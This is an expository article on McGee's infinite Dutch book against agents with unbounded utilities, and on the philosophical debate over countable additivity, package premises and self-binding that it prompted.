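# McGee's airtight Dutch book against agents with unbounded utilities

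## The bets McGee proposed

In 1999 the philosopher and logician Vann McGee published "An Airtight Dutch Book" in the journal *Analysis*. The paper belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose under uncertainty. McGee described an infinite list of bets on a fair coin. An agent who chooses by expected utility, and whose utilities have no upper limit, finds each bet favorable, but if she takes them all she ends up worse off however the coin lands. Philosophers who accept the paper's arithmetic disagree about whether anything has gone wrong and, if so, what.

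### Utility and Dutch books

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose a bet on a fair coin toss leaves the agent 3 units of utility better off on tails and 1 unit worse off on heads. Relative to not betting, its expected utility is ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. According to orthodox decision theory, she should choose the option with the highest expected utility, so she should bet if her only alternative is not betting.

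A utility function is unbounded if, for every number, some outcome has a higher utility. Each outcome can still have a finite utility. For example, someone who values each extra year of life as much as the year before has an unbounded utility function, but no particular number of years has infinite utility for them. Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven outweighs any earthly sacrifice, does depend on an outcome with infinite utility, and many people reject it for that reason. McGee's bets contain no infinite prize, so that objection doesn't apply to them.

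A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee a loss. In an example from 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020), someone is 50% confident that it will rain today and 60% confident that it won't. They will pay 50 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they spend $1.10 to collect $1. The usual diagnosis is that these confidence levels add up to more than 100%, which breaks the rules of probability, and that the sure loss is a sign of the mistake.

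That diagnosis depends on a companion theorem, that no Dutch book exists against an agent whose betting prices obey the probability rules. Hájek explains in *Dutch Book Arguments* that the threat of a sure loss is no reason to obey a rule if those who obey it face the same threat. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved the theorem independently in 1955, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that they allowed only finitely many bets. McGee's agent obeys all the rules of probability, but the bookmaker has infinitely many bets to offer.

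McGee's stakes are units of utility, not money. Monetary stakes would complicate the argument because people rarely value money in proportion to the amount. Hájek gives the example of someone who needs one more dollar for the bus home and will sensibly gamble at poor odds to get it. In McGee's bets, "winning 3" means ending up in an outcome 3 units better than the agent would otherwise have had, so the results of different bets can be added together.

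Diminishing returns to money therefore do not protect the agent. Suppose each doubling of her wealth adds one unit of utility. To pay a prize of 12 units, the bookmaker must multiply her wealth by 4,096. To pay 80 units, he must multiply it by a 25-digit number. These sums are absurd, but she still values them at exactly 12 and 80 units. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the general point in *Trust in Bayes*, an essay on McGee's argument, that utility need not be proportional to anything, as long as it keeps growing past every limit. Diminishing returns protect her only if they are so sharp that her utility levels off below some ceiling, which makes it bounded.

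### The coin bets

A bookmaker is going to toss a fair coin until it lands tails. Before the first toss he offers the agent a list of bets, which Lopez-Wild, in *Countable Dutch Book Arguments*, sets out with pounds in place of units of utility:

- Bet 1: the agent loses 1 if the first toss is heads and wins 3 if it is tails.
- Bet 2: she loses 4 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and wins 12 if it comes on toss 2.
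- Bet 3: she loses 12 if the first tails comes on toss 2 and wins 32 if it comes on toss 3.
- Bet n+1, for every n from 1 upward: she loses (n+1)2ⁿ if the first tails comes on toss n and wins (n+2)2ⁿ⁺¹ if it comes on toss n+1.

In every case not mentioned, the bet is void.

| | First tails on toss 1 | On toss 2 | On toss 3 | On toss 4 | Never tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
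| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0 | |
| Bet 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3/2 − 1/2 = 1 |
| Bet 2 | −4 | +12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 + 3 = 1 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −12 | +32 | 0 | 0 | −3 + 4 = 1 |
| Bet 4 | 0 | 0 | −32 | +80 | 0 | −4 + 5 = 1 |
| Bet 5 (also +192 on toss 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −80 | 0 | −5 + 6 = 1 |
| Each later bet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **All bets together** | **−1** | **−1** | **−1** | **−1** | **−1** | |

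Each row is a good bet. The chance that the first tails comes on toss n is 1/2ⁿ, and the stakes contain a factor of 2ⁿ that cancels it. The possible loss on bet n+1 therefore contributes −(n+1) to the expected utility and the possible win contributes n+2, so the total is 1 for every n.

Every column adds up to a loss of 1 for the agent. If the first toss is tails, she wins 3 on bet 1 and loses 4 on bet 2. If the first tails comes on some later toss n, she loses 1 on bet 1, wins (n+1)2ⁿ on bet n, and loses the same amount on bet n+1. If the coin never lands tails, she loses 1 on bet 1 and the other bets don't count. At most three of the infinitely many bets lead to a gain or loss, so they are easy to settle. The bookmaker can even collect his 1 without tossing the coin, as he does in the version told in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003).

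Their version uses different numbers, which secondhand readers of the argument often see instead of McGee's. Ivan offers Bill Gates a first bet that gains 3 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and loses 1 if tails never comes. The second bet loses 4 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and gains 9 if it comes on toss 2. The third loses 10 on toss 2 and gains 21 on toss 3, and the fourth loses 22 on toss 3 and gains 45 on toss 4. If Bill takes every bet, he again loses 1 in every case. The expected gain falls from 1.5 on the first bet to 0.25 on the second and halves with each bet after that, whereas it stays at 1 in McGee's version, so the argument doesn't require the bets to be equally favorable.

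The construction doesn't depend on a coin either. Take any infinite list of events of which at most one can happen, with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, all above zero. On bet 1, let the agent lose 1 if event 1 doesn't happen and win (2 − p₁)/p₁ if it does. On bet n+1, let her lose (n+1)/pₙ if event n happens and win (n+2)/pₙ₊₁ if event n+1 happens. Each bet has an expected utility of 1, but together they lose 1 in every case, by the same arithmetic as before. When pₙ = 1/2ⁿ, these are the coin bets. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a blog essay that argues for bounded utility, presents McGee's result in this more general style, as a series of bets on which proposition in a list is the first to be false.

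### What the argument assumes

The agent must hold infinitely many states of the world possible, and must give positive probability to infinitely many separate events, such as "first tails on toss 9". The individual states can have probability zero, as any particular endless sequence of heads and tails does. This requirement is hard to refuse, because an agent who refused it would have to be certain that the coin could not take more than some particular number of tosses to land tails. Weatherson (2005), in *Dutch Books and Infinity*, calls anyone who meets this requirement and has unbounded utility a "Hopeful Ignoramus", and adds that, given how much most of us don't know, being an ignoramus in this sense is rationally required.

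The agent's utility must have no upper limit because the prizes grow without limit. The probabilities of mutually exclusive events can't add up to more than 1, so in an infinite list they must shrink toward zero, and the prizes must grow to make up for it. If her utility were capped at 1,000 units above its current level, the bookmaker couldn't offer bet 7, which requires a prize of 1,024. He would have to stop after six bets, which together are worth taking, with an expected utility of 6.

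The losses grow too, so if each bet is taken alone, the argument needs utilities with no lower limit as well as no upper limit. But if the agent takes the bets in order, having no upper limit is enough, because each large loss only cancels a win from earlier bets and she never risks being more than 1 unit down overall.

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* explicitly assumes that the casino has unlimited utility to hand out. The agent must also believe this. A reader's comment under the essay describes an agent who gets one unit of utility from each planet in the universe and gives probability 1/2ⁿ to there being exactly n planets. Her utility function has no upper limit, but she should still expect the bookmaker to fail to deliver the large prizes. Promising more planets won't tempt her, because the probability that they exist falls faster than their number rises. McGee's bets therefore work only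 against agents with unbounded utility who also think that enormous prizes are available at the stated odds.

Finally, the agent judges each bet on its own and accepts every one that has positive expected utility. The standard theory would only permit her to take a merely fair bet, but McGee sets the stakes so that it *requires* her to take each of his. She ends up with a net loss in every possible outcome. Lopez-Wild, borrowing terms from Richard Pettigrew's book *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020), classes this result as "strong" and "full" exploitation. Most of McGee's critics object to the step from taking each bet to taking all of them.

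### All at once or one after another

The bookmaker can offer the bets in two ways. He can present the whole list at once and ask the agent to specify which bets she takes and which she turns down. Or he can offer them one at a time, waiting for her answer to each before offering the next. To get through an infinite list in finite time, he has to speed up. For example, if he spends half an hour on the first bet and half as long on each later bet as on the one before, an hour is enough for all of them. McGee considered both versions, which he called "static" and "dynamic", and Arntzenius and colleagues treat them as separate problems. In the static version, the agent makes a single choice and can look at the total before she answers. In the dynamic version, she decides only on the next bet, and what she ought to do may depend on whether she can commit herself in advance.

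In a passage that *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* reproduces, McGee granted that mortals never get the chance to make infinitely many bets, and that a person whose interest in decision theory is purely practical "needn't fret over the example". His reason for pursuing it was theoretical. He wanted "a standard of rationality so steadfast" that an agent could rely on it even when facing infinitely many choices, and he thought it would be surprising if having only finitely many choices to make were "a prerequisite for rationality".

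This is an appeal to what a good theory should look like. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* agrees with McGee's general direction but finds the passage "more poetic than satisfying". There is, however, a stronger case for it. Hardly anyone still defends Dutch book arguments as practical warnings, since people can refuse to bet and rarely meet bookmakers who know their exact degrees of confidence. Those who still use the arguments mostly take them to reveal something about rationality in the abstract, and Weatherson observes that on such a view the infinite cases have to count too. A philosopher who uses an imaginary bookmaker to defend the rules of probability therefore can't easily object that McGee's is imaginary. This reply won't persuade someone who never accepted Dutch book arguments.

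### What McGee concluded

The word "airtight" fits the bets for two reasons. One is that the agent loses even though she has made no mistake about probability. She correctly believes that the coin is fair, and her probabilities satisfy all the usual rules, including countable additivity, which says that the probability that one of countably many mutually exclusive events happens equals the sum of their probabilities. Ernest Adams had already constructed an infinite Dutch book in *On Rational Betting Systems* (1962), which PhilArchive lists among McGee's references, but his victims violate countable additivity, so one can tell them to correct their beliefs.

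McGee's bets also make the agent lose in every case. In Yudkowsky's retelling, she loses 1 if the first toss is tails and wins 3 if the first tails comes on toss 2, and the later bets are shifted to match. If the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero, all those bets are void and she breaks even. With McGee's bet 1, she loses 1 whenever the first toss is heads, including when every toss is heads.

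McGee's readers have attributed two different conclusions to him. Yudkowsky takes him to argue that every rational mind must have an upper limit on its utility, and *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* uses the result to argue the same thing. Lopez-Wild groups McGee with Pettigrew, who concludes from the same bets that being open to an infinite Dutch book is "no marker of irrationality".

McGee's own statement, on the opening page of the paper, is more guarded than either. He wrote that "no rational plan of action is available" where there can be infinitely many bets "over an unbounded utility scale". This leaves open which of the two conditions to give up. Other evidence somewhat favors the first reading. Neel Krishnaswami, who had a copy of the paper and passed it to Yudkowsky, reported in a comment under *Trust in Bayes* that McGee also observed that the problem disappears when utilities are bounded,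 because expected utilities then add up as they should. And McGee's answer about finite lives rules out the reply that rational agents only ever face finitely many choices. If that reply fails and the standard of rationality must stay steadfast, the unbounded scale is the obvious thing to give up.

To prove that rational agents have bounded utilities, McGee needs both the bets and the premise that a rational agent always has some rational plan open to her. Anyone who shares Pettigrew's view should deny that premise. If no agent with unbounded utilities has a rational plan, however well she reasons, then her lack of one is bad luck. She could refuse all the bets and lose nothing, but by her own theory she should accept each bet considered individually.

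## Why good bets add up to a sure loss

An agent who takes McGee's bets in order holds a package worth having until she holds all of them. After the first N bets she is down 1 in every case, but she also wins a prize of (N+1)2ᴺ if the first tails comes on toss N. Bet 1 gives her a prize of 4 if the first tails comes on toss 1, which would leave her 3 ahead. Bet 2 takes back that 4 and gives her 12 if the first tails comes on toss 2 instead. Every later bet likewise cancels the prize she holds and puts a bigger one on the next toss.

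| Bets taken | Chance of the prize | Prize | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 32 | 3 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 11,264 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 22,020,096 | 20 |
| All | none | none | −1 |

With ten bets, a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning 11,264 adds 11 to the expected utility, and subtracting the loss of 1 leaves 10. An eleventh bet would halve the chance of the prize but more than double its size.

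Suppose the first tails comes on toss 7. The agent's total is −1 after each of the first six bets, 1,023 after the seventh, and −1 from the eighth bet on. In every other case, too, her total settles at −1 after finitely many bets. But no finite number of bets is enough to settle it in all cases, because after n bets she is still ahead if the first tails comes on toss n. If she takes all the infinitely many bets, the next bet cancels any prize she wins, so she ends at −1 in every case.

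### Two ways of adding up the same table

Multiplying each entry in the table of McGee's bets by the probability at the top of its column makes each row add up to 1, the expected utility of that bet. Adding row by row therefore gives the sum of the bets' expected utilities, 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. The columns add up to −1/2, −1/4, −1/8 and so on, so adding column by column gives −1, the expected utility of all the bets taken together. For finitely many bets, these two totals are always equal.

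The bets' expected utilities need not have an infinite total. In the version Arntzenius and colleagues use, they add up to only 2. An agent who takes the first four bets loses 1 if the first tails comes by toss 3, wins 45 if it comes on toss 4, and otherwise breaks even, for an expected utility of 31/16. Further bets bring this closer to 2, but the complete package is still worth −1.

By a standard theorem, the order of addition can't matter when all the entries, with their minus signs removed, have a finite total. Neither version meets this condition. In the gentler version, the fourth bet's expected utility is only 1/16, the difference between a possible gain worth 45/16 and a possible loss worth 44/16. In later bets, the gain and the loss are each worth nearly 3, and infinitely many amounts of that size have no finite total.

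When two packages of bets both have finite expected utilities, those utilities always add up correctly. A comment under *Trust in Bayes* objects that expectations can fail to add up even for two packages, using a similar list of bets split into the odd-numbered and the even-numbered ones. As the agent takes more of the odd bets, her expected utility approaches 1/3, and for the even bets it approaches 1/6, so if all the bets together are worth −1, the two halves seem not to add up to the whole. However, neither half has an expected utility. If the agent takes all the odd bets and adds up the cases in order of tosses, she gets −1/2 + 3/4 − 10/8 + 21/16 and so on, which does not converge. Arntzenius and colleagues make the same point about the odd-numbered bets in their own version.

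### The general recipe

The bookmaker can adapt the bets to another list of events, choosing any prizes large enough to make each bet favorable. Suppose that after n bets the agent has lost 1 whatever happens, but holds a prize that pays Aₙ if event n occurs. If pₙ is the probability of event n, bet 1 is favorable when p₁A₁ is more than 1. Each later bet replaces the current prize with a new one, and is favorable when the new prize is worth more in expectation, so that pₙ₊₁Aₙ₊₁ is greater than pₙAₙ.

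How large the prizes must be depends on how fast the probabilities shrink. Suppose an urn holds one black and one white ball. Someone draws a ball at random and, whenever it is white, puts it back with another white ball. The chance that the first black ball comes on draw n is 1/(n(n+1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. A prize of (n+1)(3n−1) on draw n is enough, so the first four prizes are 4, 15, 32 and 55. Their expected values are 2, 2½, 2⅔ and 2¾, so each bet is favorable. On draw 10 the prize is 319, compared with 11,264 for the coin.

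### What a limit on utility does

This recipe fails against an agent with bounded utility because its prizes, however slowly they grow, eventually pass every limit. The bounded convergence theorem rules out any other recipe a bookmaker might try against her. If the agent's total approaches a fixed value in every case as she takes more bets, and always stays between two fixed limits, then the expected utilities of the partial packages approach the expected utility of the complete one.

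Suppose the totals in the coin example always stay between −1,000 and 1,000. The chance that the first 20 tosses are all heads is about one in a million, so those cases can't change a package's expected utility by more than about 0.001. In the other 20 cases, the totals have all settled after some finite number of bets. From then on, the partial packages have nearly the same expected utility as the complete one, and we can make the difference as small as we like by considering more tosses. If every bet improves on the package before it, the partial packages have positive and rising expected utilities, so the complete package must have a positive expected utility too and can't be a loss in every case.

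An upper limit on utility is enough to prevent the sure loss, even without a lower limit. The sure loss requires unlikely cases to prop up the value of the partial packages and then drop out of the complete one. With an upper limit, unlikely cases can't prop up that value, so the complete package is worth at least the value that the partial packages approach. This follows from a mathematical result called Fatou's lemma.

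But an agent whose utility has no lower limit has the opposite problem: she refuses every bet in a series that would add up to a sure gain. Suppose the bookmaker offers McGee's bets with gains and losses swapped. After N bets, the agent is up 1 in every case, but also owes (N+1)2ᴺ if the first tails comes on toss N. Each new bet cancels that debt and puts a larger one on the next toss, which lowers her expected utility by 1, so she refuses it. If she took all the bets, no debt would remain and she would gain 1 for certain. An upper limit doesn't help, because her utility never rises more than 1 above its starting point. The bookmaker can't lead her into a sure loss this way, but only an agent with limits in both directions avoids both problems.

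### The Dutch book for countable additivity

The proof for the coin used the fact that the chance of a long run of heads shrinks toward zero, which follows from countable additivity. Without countable additivity, an agent can lose to infinitely many bets even if her utility is bounded.

In a story by Arntzenius and colleagues, God picks one planet from an infinite list, and the angel Gabriel thinks every planet is equally likely. He can't give each planet the same positive real probability, because the total would exceed 1, so suppose he gives each one probability zero (the story uses an infinitesimal). These probabilities add up to zero, although he is certain that God will pick one of the planets. For each planet n, Satan offers a bet in which Gabriel pays 2 if God picks that planet and receives 1/2ⁿ if not. Gabriel finds every bet favorable. If he takes them all, he will lose 2 on exactly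 one bet and win less than 1 in total on the others.

Lopez-Wild sets out the general version, which works against any violation of the rule. Suppose an event can happen in infinitely many mutually exclusive ways, and the agent's probability for the event exceeds the sum of her probabilities for the ways by some amount d. She buys a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and sells a similar ticket on each of the ways, with every ticket priced at her probability that it will pay. If the event happens, she collects 1 on her ticket and pays 1 on one she sold, and if it doesn't, no ticket pays. She loses d either way, because she paid d more for her ticket than she received for the others.

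According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ernest Adams, Richard Jeffrey and Jon Williamson all used a Dutch book of this kind to defend countable additivity. Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, two founders of the modern theory of subjective probability, did not accept the rule as a requirement on rational belief. The rule forbids Gabriel's even spread of probability, which at least looks permissible for someone with no reason to favor one planet over another. Howson explains in *Beyond Finite Additivity* that de Finetti also thought the Dutch book begged the question, because it needs infinitely many bets.

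McGee's bets seem to support de Finetti, who rejected countable additivity. Pettigrew's book *Dutch Book Arguments* presents such arguments for several principles, but Lopez-Wild reports that Pettigrew rejects the Dutch book argument for countable additivity. That argument needs the premise that an agent is irrational if infinitely many bets can guarantee her a loss. McGee's agent is a counterexample to this premise because she obeys countable additivity and still loses.

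This is too quick, because Satan needs no stake above 2 to beat Gabriel, whereas McGee's bookmaker needs stakes that grow without bound. A defender of countable additivity can replace the premise about all infinite sets of bets with a narrower one, provided that some well-motivated restriction on those sets allows the book against someone who violates it but excludes McGee's.

### Which infinite packages should count

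The statistician David Freedman described such a class in unpublished lecture notes from 2003, which Lopez-Wild discusses. Freedman allowed an infinite package only if its partial totals converge in every case and all stay within one fixed limit. The general book against a violator qualifies, because the agent's total stays between −1 and 1 however many tickets she has sold. McGee's bets don't qualify, because the prize grows without limit. Under this restriction, everyone who violates countable additivity can be Dutch booked, and the bounded convergence theorem implies that no one who obeys it can be.

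Lopez-Wild proposes a wider class, the packages whose partial totals "converge in mean", which the paper defines as the expected values of the partial packages approaching the expected value of the complete one. McGee's bets fail this test because the partial packages have expected values of 1, 2, 3 and so on, which do not approach the complete package's expected value of −1. Lopez-Wild claims that if we allow all the packages that pass, a Dutch book exists against exactly the agents who violate countable additivity.

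But Lopez-Wild's rule also excludes the book that the argument relies on, the general one against a violator. After any finite number of trades at prices the agent considers fair, the package is worth 0 by her own probabilities. The complete package is a fixed loss of d, so it is worth −d by anyone's probabilities. The rule excludes the book because a sequence of zeros doesn't approach −d.

Lopez-Wild's argument is about bets that the agent is rationally *required* to accept, so each must have positive expected value for her. The expected value of the partial packages therefore starts above zero and rises with each added bet. If the packages converge in mean, the complete package also has positive expected value, so it cannot lose in every case. Requiring convergence in mean therefore rules out every Dutch book of this kind, whether or not the agent obeys countable additivity.

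Bets that are merely fair can, in some cases, converge in mean and still add up to a sure loss. Gabriel could give away a ticket on each planet n that pays 1/n if God picks that planet. He would lose something whichever planet God picked, and by his probabilities these bets converge in mean. But no such book works against a violator who gives planet 1 a probability of 1/4 and spreads the rest evenly over the other planets. Her loss if God picks planet 1 makes the expected value of the complete package negative, while the partial packages are all worth 0, so the bets can't converge in mean.

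The mistake seems to come from the step that connects the two classes. Lopez-Wild says that Freedman's packages all converge in mean, and cites the dominated convergence theorem, which generalizes the bounded convergence theorem. But the dominated convergence theorem assumes countable additivity, which the violator's probabilities lack. We could measure convergence by someone else's probabilities, but we would have to choose that person carefully. For example, someone who thinks that the coin lands tails three-quarters of the time gives the Nth prize an expected value of 3(N+1)/2ᴺ. This shrinks to zero as N grows, so McGee's bets also converge in mean by that person's probabilities.

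The paper's definition is also weaker than the standard one, which requires the expected *size* of the difference between the partial and complete packages to approach zero. Suppose the agent's total after stage N is a gain of 2ᴺ if the first tails comes on toss N, a loss of 2ᴺ⁺¹ if it comes on the next toss, and zero otherwise. The total eventually settles at zero in every case, and its expected value is zero after every stage, so Lopez-Wild's condition holds. But the expected size of the difference is always 2, so the example doesn't meet the standard definition. The argument would still fail under the standard definition, because any package that meets it also meets the weaker one.

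Freedman's limit on payoffs avoids these problems because it doesn't refer to anyone's probabilities. Stern and Kadane (2013) give another workable rule in *Coherence of Countably Many Bets*. They break every bet down into tickets and require that the prices of all the tickets, bought or sold, have a finite total, and that the agent's balance converge in every case. They prove that under this rule, too, a Dutch book exists against exactly the violators. The tickets in the general book cost at most 2 in total. McGee's bet n+1 amounts to selling tickets worth n+1 and buying tickets worth n+2, so the prices in his package have no finite total.

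Stern and Kadane's rule ensures that the price of a package of bets doesn't depend on the order in which the agent settles them. This is a better motivation than Lopez-Wild's reason for excluding McGee's bets, which is that real betting involves a limited amount of cash. Real betting also involves a limited number of bets, so that reason would exclude the Dutch book against the violator too. Stern and Kadane show what can happen when the order affects the price by using a different Dutch book, which also works against agents who obey countable additivity.

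To apply this to McGee's coin, let ticket n pay 2ⁿ/n if the first tails comes on toss n. Its fair price is 1/n. The agent buys the odd-numbered tickets and sells the even-numbered ones, repeatedly making two purchases and then one sale. Her net cost is 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 and so on, or about 1.04. Between these trades, she also makes the reverse of each one, in numerical order, receiving 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on, or about 0.69. The tickets all cancel out, leaving her with a loss of about 0.35 even though each trade was fair.

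Stern and Kadane prove that if we require only that the price and the balance of a package be defined, the only safe agents are those who both obey countable additivity and do not give positive probability to infinitely many mutually exclusive events. Hardly anyone could meet the second condition, for the same reason that hardly anyone could reject McGee's assumption about the coin.

Anyone who thinks rational agents have bounded utilities doesn't need these restrictions. If an agent's utility is bounded, the utility of every package of bets she can be offered stays within a fixed limit, so she is vulnerable to infinite Dutch books only if she violates countable additivity. McGee's bets therefore count against the Dutch book argument for countable additivity only if it can be rational to have unbounded utilities.

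## Whether a sure loss from infinitely many bets shows irrationality

To convict McGee's agent of irrationality, a critic needs four steps:

1. An agent with unbounded utility judges each of the bets favorable.
2. Anyone who judges every bet in a package favorable must, to be consistent, judge the whole package favorable.
3. The agent can work out that all the bets together are a sure loss, so she must also judge the package unfavorable.
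4. Holding both judgments is irrational.

Arntzenius and colleagues think this is the best argument for treating a sure loss as a symptom of irrationality. It is meant to show that the agent contradicts herself, so it applies even if she never meets a bookmaker. But Arntzenius and colleagues reject step 2, the package premise.

The package premise is true of finitely many bets. A bet is favorable here if adding it raises the agent's expected utility whichever of the other bets she takes. If she starts with no bets and adds them one at a time, each addition is an improvement, so the finished package is better than nothing. If the list is infinite, no single addition completes the package, so this reasoning does not show that the whole package is better than nothing.

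McGee's bets are favorable even in this demanding sense. Suppose the agent takes every bet except bet 5. She keeps the win of 80 on toss 4 that bet 5 would have cancelled, but she loses 192 from bet 6 on toss 5 with nothing to offset it. Her expected utility is −1 + 80/16 − 192/32 = −2, compared with −1 if she takes them all. Each further bet she drops lowers her expected utility by another 1, yet if she dropped every bet it would be 0.

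### Deciding on all the bets at once

Arntzenius and colleagues argue against the package premise with a story in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take whichever she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) gives the first piece a utility of 1/2 for Eve, the second 1/4 and so on, and gives leaving Eden a utility of −10.

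Taking any given piece dominates refusing it. If Eve takes finitely many of the others, she can have this one too and stay. If she takes infinitely many of the others, she has to leave anyway, and taking this one gets her more apple. But if she takes every piece, she ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she could have had 0 by taking none. Rationality can't require her to take every piece, so it can't always require her to take the dominant option on each one.

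The advice seems right because it works when there are finitely many options. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine someone choosing an outfit who has green pants that go better with everything than any other pants do. With finitely many outfits, one must be the best, and it must include the green pants, since swapping them in would improve any outfit without them. But Eve has no best option, because whatever finite number of pieces she takes, one more would have been better.

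If the bookmaker presents the whole list of bets at once, the agent is choosing between packages of bets. Taking every bet is worse than taking none, which is worse than taking the first ten, which is worse than taking the first eleven. She should take some finite number of them. Arntzenius and colleagues do not rank packages whose expected utility is undefined, such as the odd-numbered bets.

This leaves the question of how many bets she should take. Meacham suggests that when there is no best option, an agent may pick some large n and choose any option whose expected utility is within 1/10ⁿ of the upper limit, or at least 10ⁿ if there is no upper limit. In Ivan's version of the bets, the first ten already bring Bill within 0.001 of the limit of 2. In McGee's version, every extra bet adds 1, so any stopping point is arbitrary. That is awkward, but agents with bounded utilities can also lack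 a best option. For example, if God let someone choose any finite lifespan, and each extra year added a little to a utility that never passed some ceiling, there would always be a better choice than the one she made.

A defender of the package premise could object that Eve's pieces of apple aren't bets. Leaving Eden is a penalty on the whole collection, on top of what each piece is worth. McGee's bookmaker imposes no such penalty, and in every case the agent's total is the sum of her wins and losses on the separate bets. So perhaps the premise fails for deals in general but holds for bets that add up in this way.

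The package premise, that bets acceptable one by one are acceptable together, holds for infinitely many bets if the agent has bounded utility and obeys countable additivity, as the convergence theorems guarantee. It fails for an agent with unbounded utility, as McGee's own arithmetic shows. By the agent's theory, each single bet is worth 1, but the complete package is worth −1 and she should refuse it. These judgments conflict only if we assume the package premise, so the charge of irrationality fails when she can decide on all the bets at once.

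### Deciding on one bet at a time

If the offers come one after another, whether Eve can protect herself depends on how she can influence her later choices. If she can bind herself, which means committing irrevocably now to later choices, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. Her position is then much the same as if she had chosen a package. She could also protect herself if she believed that refusing the first piece would cause her to refuse all the rest, and that taking it would cause her to take them all.

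Such control has to be very reliable. James Dreier pointed out to Arntzenius and colleagues that if Eve has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece, she is certain to take infinitely many pieces.

Now suppose Eve can't bind herself and is sure her present choice has no influence on later ones. Planning to stop after a million pieces won't help, because when the next piece comes she will do better by taking it. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she is rationally required to take every piece and so lose her place in Eden. McGee's agent is in the same position. Taking the next bet adds 1 to her expected utility whether she is going to stop soon or take all the others.

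"Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" says that agents who take every bet and lose suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". Its example is Eve, who is offered an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. She wants each piece, but she will be expelled from Eden if she takes infinitely many. To make the verdict easier to accept, the paper replaces Eve with infinitely many advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding on one piece for her. Advisor 37 can't affect what the others do, and should therefore advise taking piece 37. The same is true of every other advisor, so Eve takes all the pieces and is expelled, although none of them has given bad advice.

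The comparison offers limited reassurance because the advisors are strangers who can't communicate, whereas Eve is one person who knows from the start where her choices will lead. Arntzenius and colleagues reply that people only make particular decisions at particular times, and that if each decision is rational, there is nothing left to criticize. They do fault someone who could have formed a helpful intention at the start and didn't bother, but they count that as a bad decision made then.

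Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle: if a decision theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, the result doesn't count against the theory. Meacham rejects it, comparing it to an earlier principle with similar problems about mixed acts, in which an agent lets a chance device choose for her. Even its supporters need to restrict it. Elga himself pointed out that a theory could tell people to maximize expected utility if they can bind themselves and to minimize it if they can't. This terrible advice would obviously count against the theory, even though only people who can't bind themselves would get it.

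Meacham's restriction excludes that example by considering only rules based on an agent's beliefs, utilities and options. But the Binding Principle is still too lenient. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay a little to swap A for C, a little more to swap C for B, and a little more to get A back. This is a money pump, a sequence of choices that each fit her preferences but together leave her worse off than an available alternative. If she could bind herself to keep A, she would lose nothing. The Binding Principle therefore implies that the pump does not count against a theory that permits circular preferences, although philosophers have long used it to argue against such theories.

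Some philosophers would accept that result. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, Martin Peterson argued in 2016 that sure-loss arguments fail for every principle that follows from maximizing expected utility, because people who accept the principle are no better off than people who don't.

Arntzenius and colleagues describe a trap with only two choices, which counts against excusing McGee's agent by blaming the infinite list of offers rather than her inability to bind herself. The case for blaming the list is that it has no last offer from which she could reason backward, as she could with finitely many offers. In the two-choice trap, a lottery sets the values of two tickets, A and B, so that whatever one is worth, the expected value of the other is at least a seventh higher. (This is possible only because each ticket has an infinite expected value before anyone learns what it is worth.)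 Two friends have agreed to share their winnings. One learns the value of A and can pay 0.01 to receive the value of B minus the value of A. The other learns the value of B and can pay 0.01 to receive the value of A minus the value of B. Each expects to gain by paying, so both pay, the two trades cancel, and together they lose 0.02, as they knew beforehand they would.

Arntzenius and colleagues say the friends are rational too. Perhaps nobody should blame them, or McGee's agent, but we can still ask whether the theory they follow is a good one. A theory that leads an agent into a loss she can foresee from the first bet isn't the steadfast standard McGee wanted. But Eve's utilities all lie between −10 and 1, so bounding utility doesn't supply that standard either.

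### Spreading the bets over many people

Arntzenius and colleagues argue more directly that unbounded utility isn't what causes the problem. If a different person takes each bet, every person has a favorable bet, but the bookmaker still collects 1 for certain. Friends numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on could do something similar without gambling if each friend n gives n dollars to the previous friend. Friend 7, for example, gives away 7 dollars and receives 8, and everyone ends up a dollar richer.

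The later bets have enormous stakes, so the people who take them still need unbounded utilities. The bookmaker can remove this requirement by splitting each bet into small shares. With McGee's numbers, four people share bet 2, and each loses 1 if the first tails comes on toss 1 and wins 3 if it comes on toss 2. Twelve people share bet 3, 32 share bet 4, and so on. No one can lose more than 1 or win more than 3, so people with bounded utilities can take part, and each share has a positive expected utility (1/4 in bet 2 and 1/12 in bet 3). The bookmaker still makes 1 however the coin lands. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that the puzzle has little to do with unbounded utilities and arises largely because the expectations of infinitely many bets need not sum to the expectation of all the bets combined.

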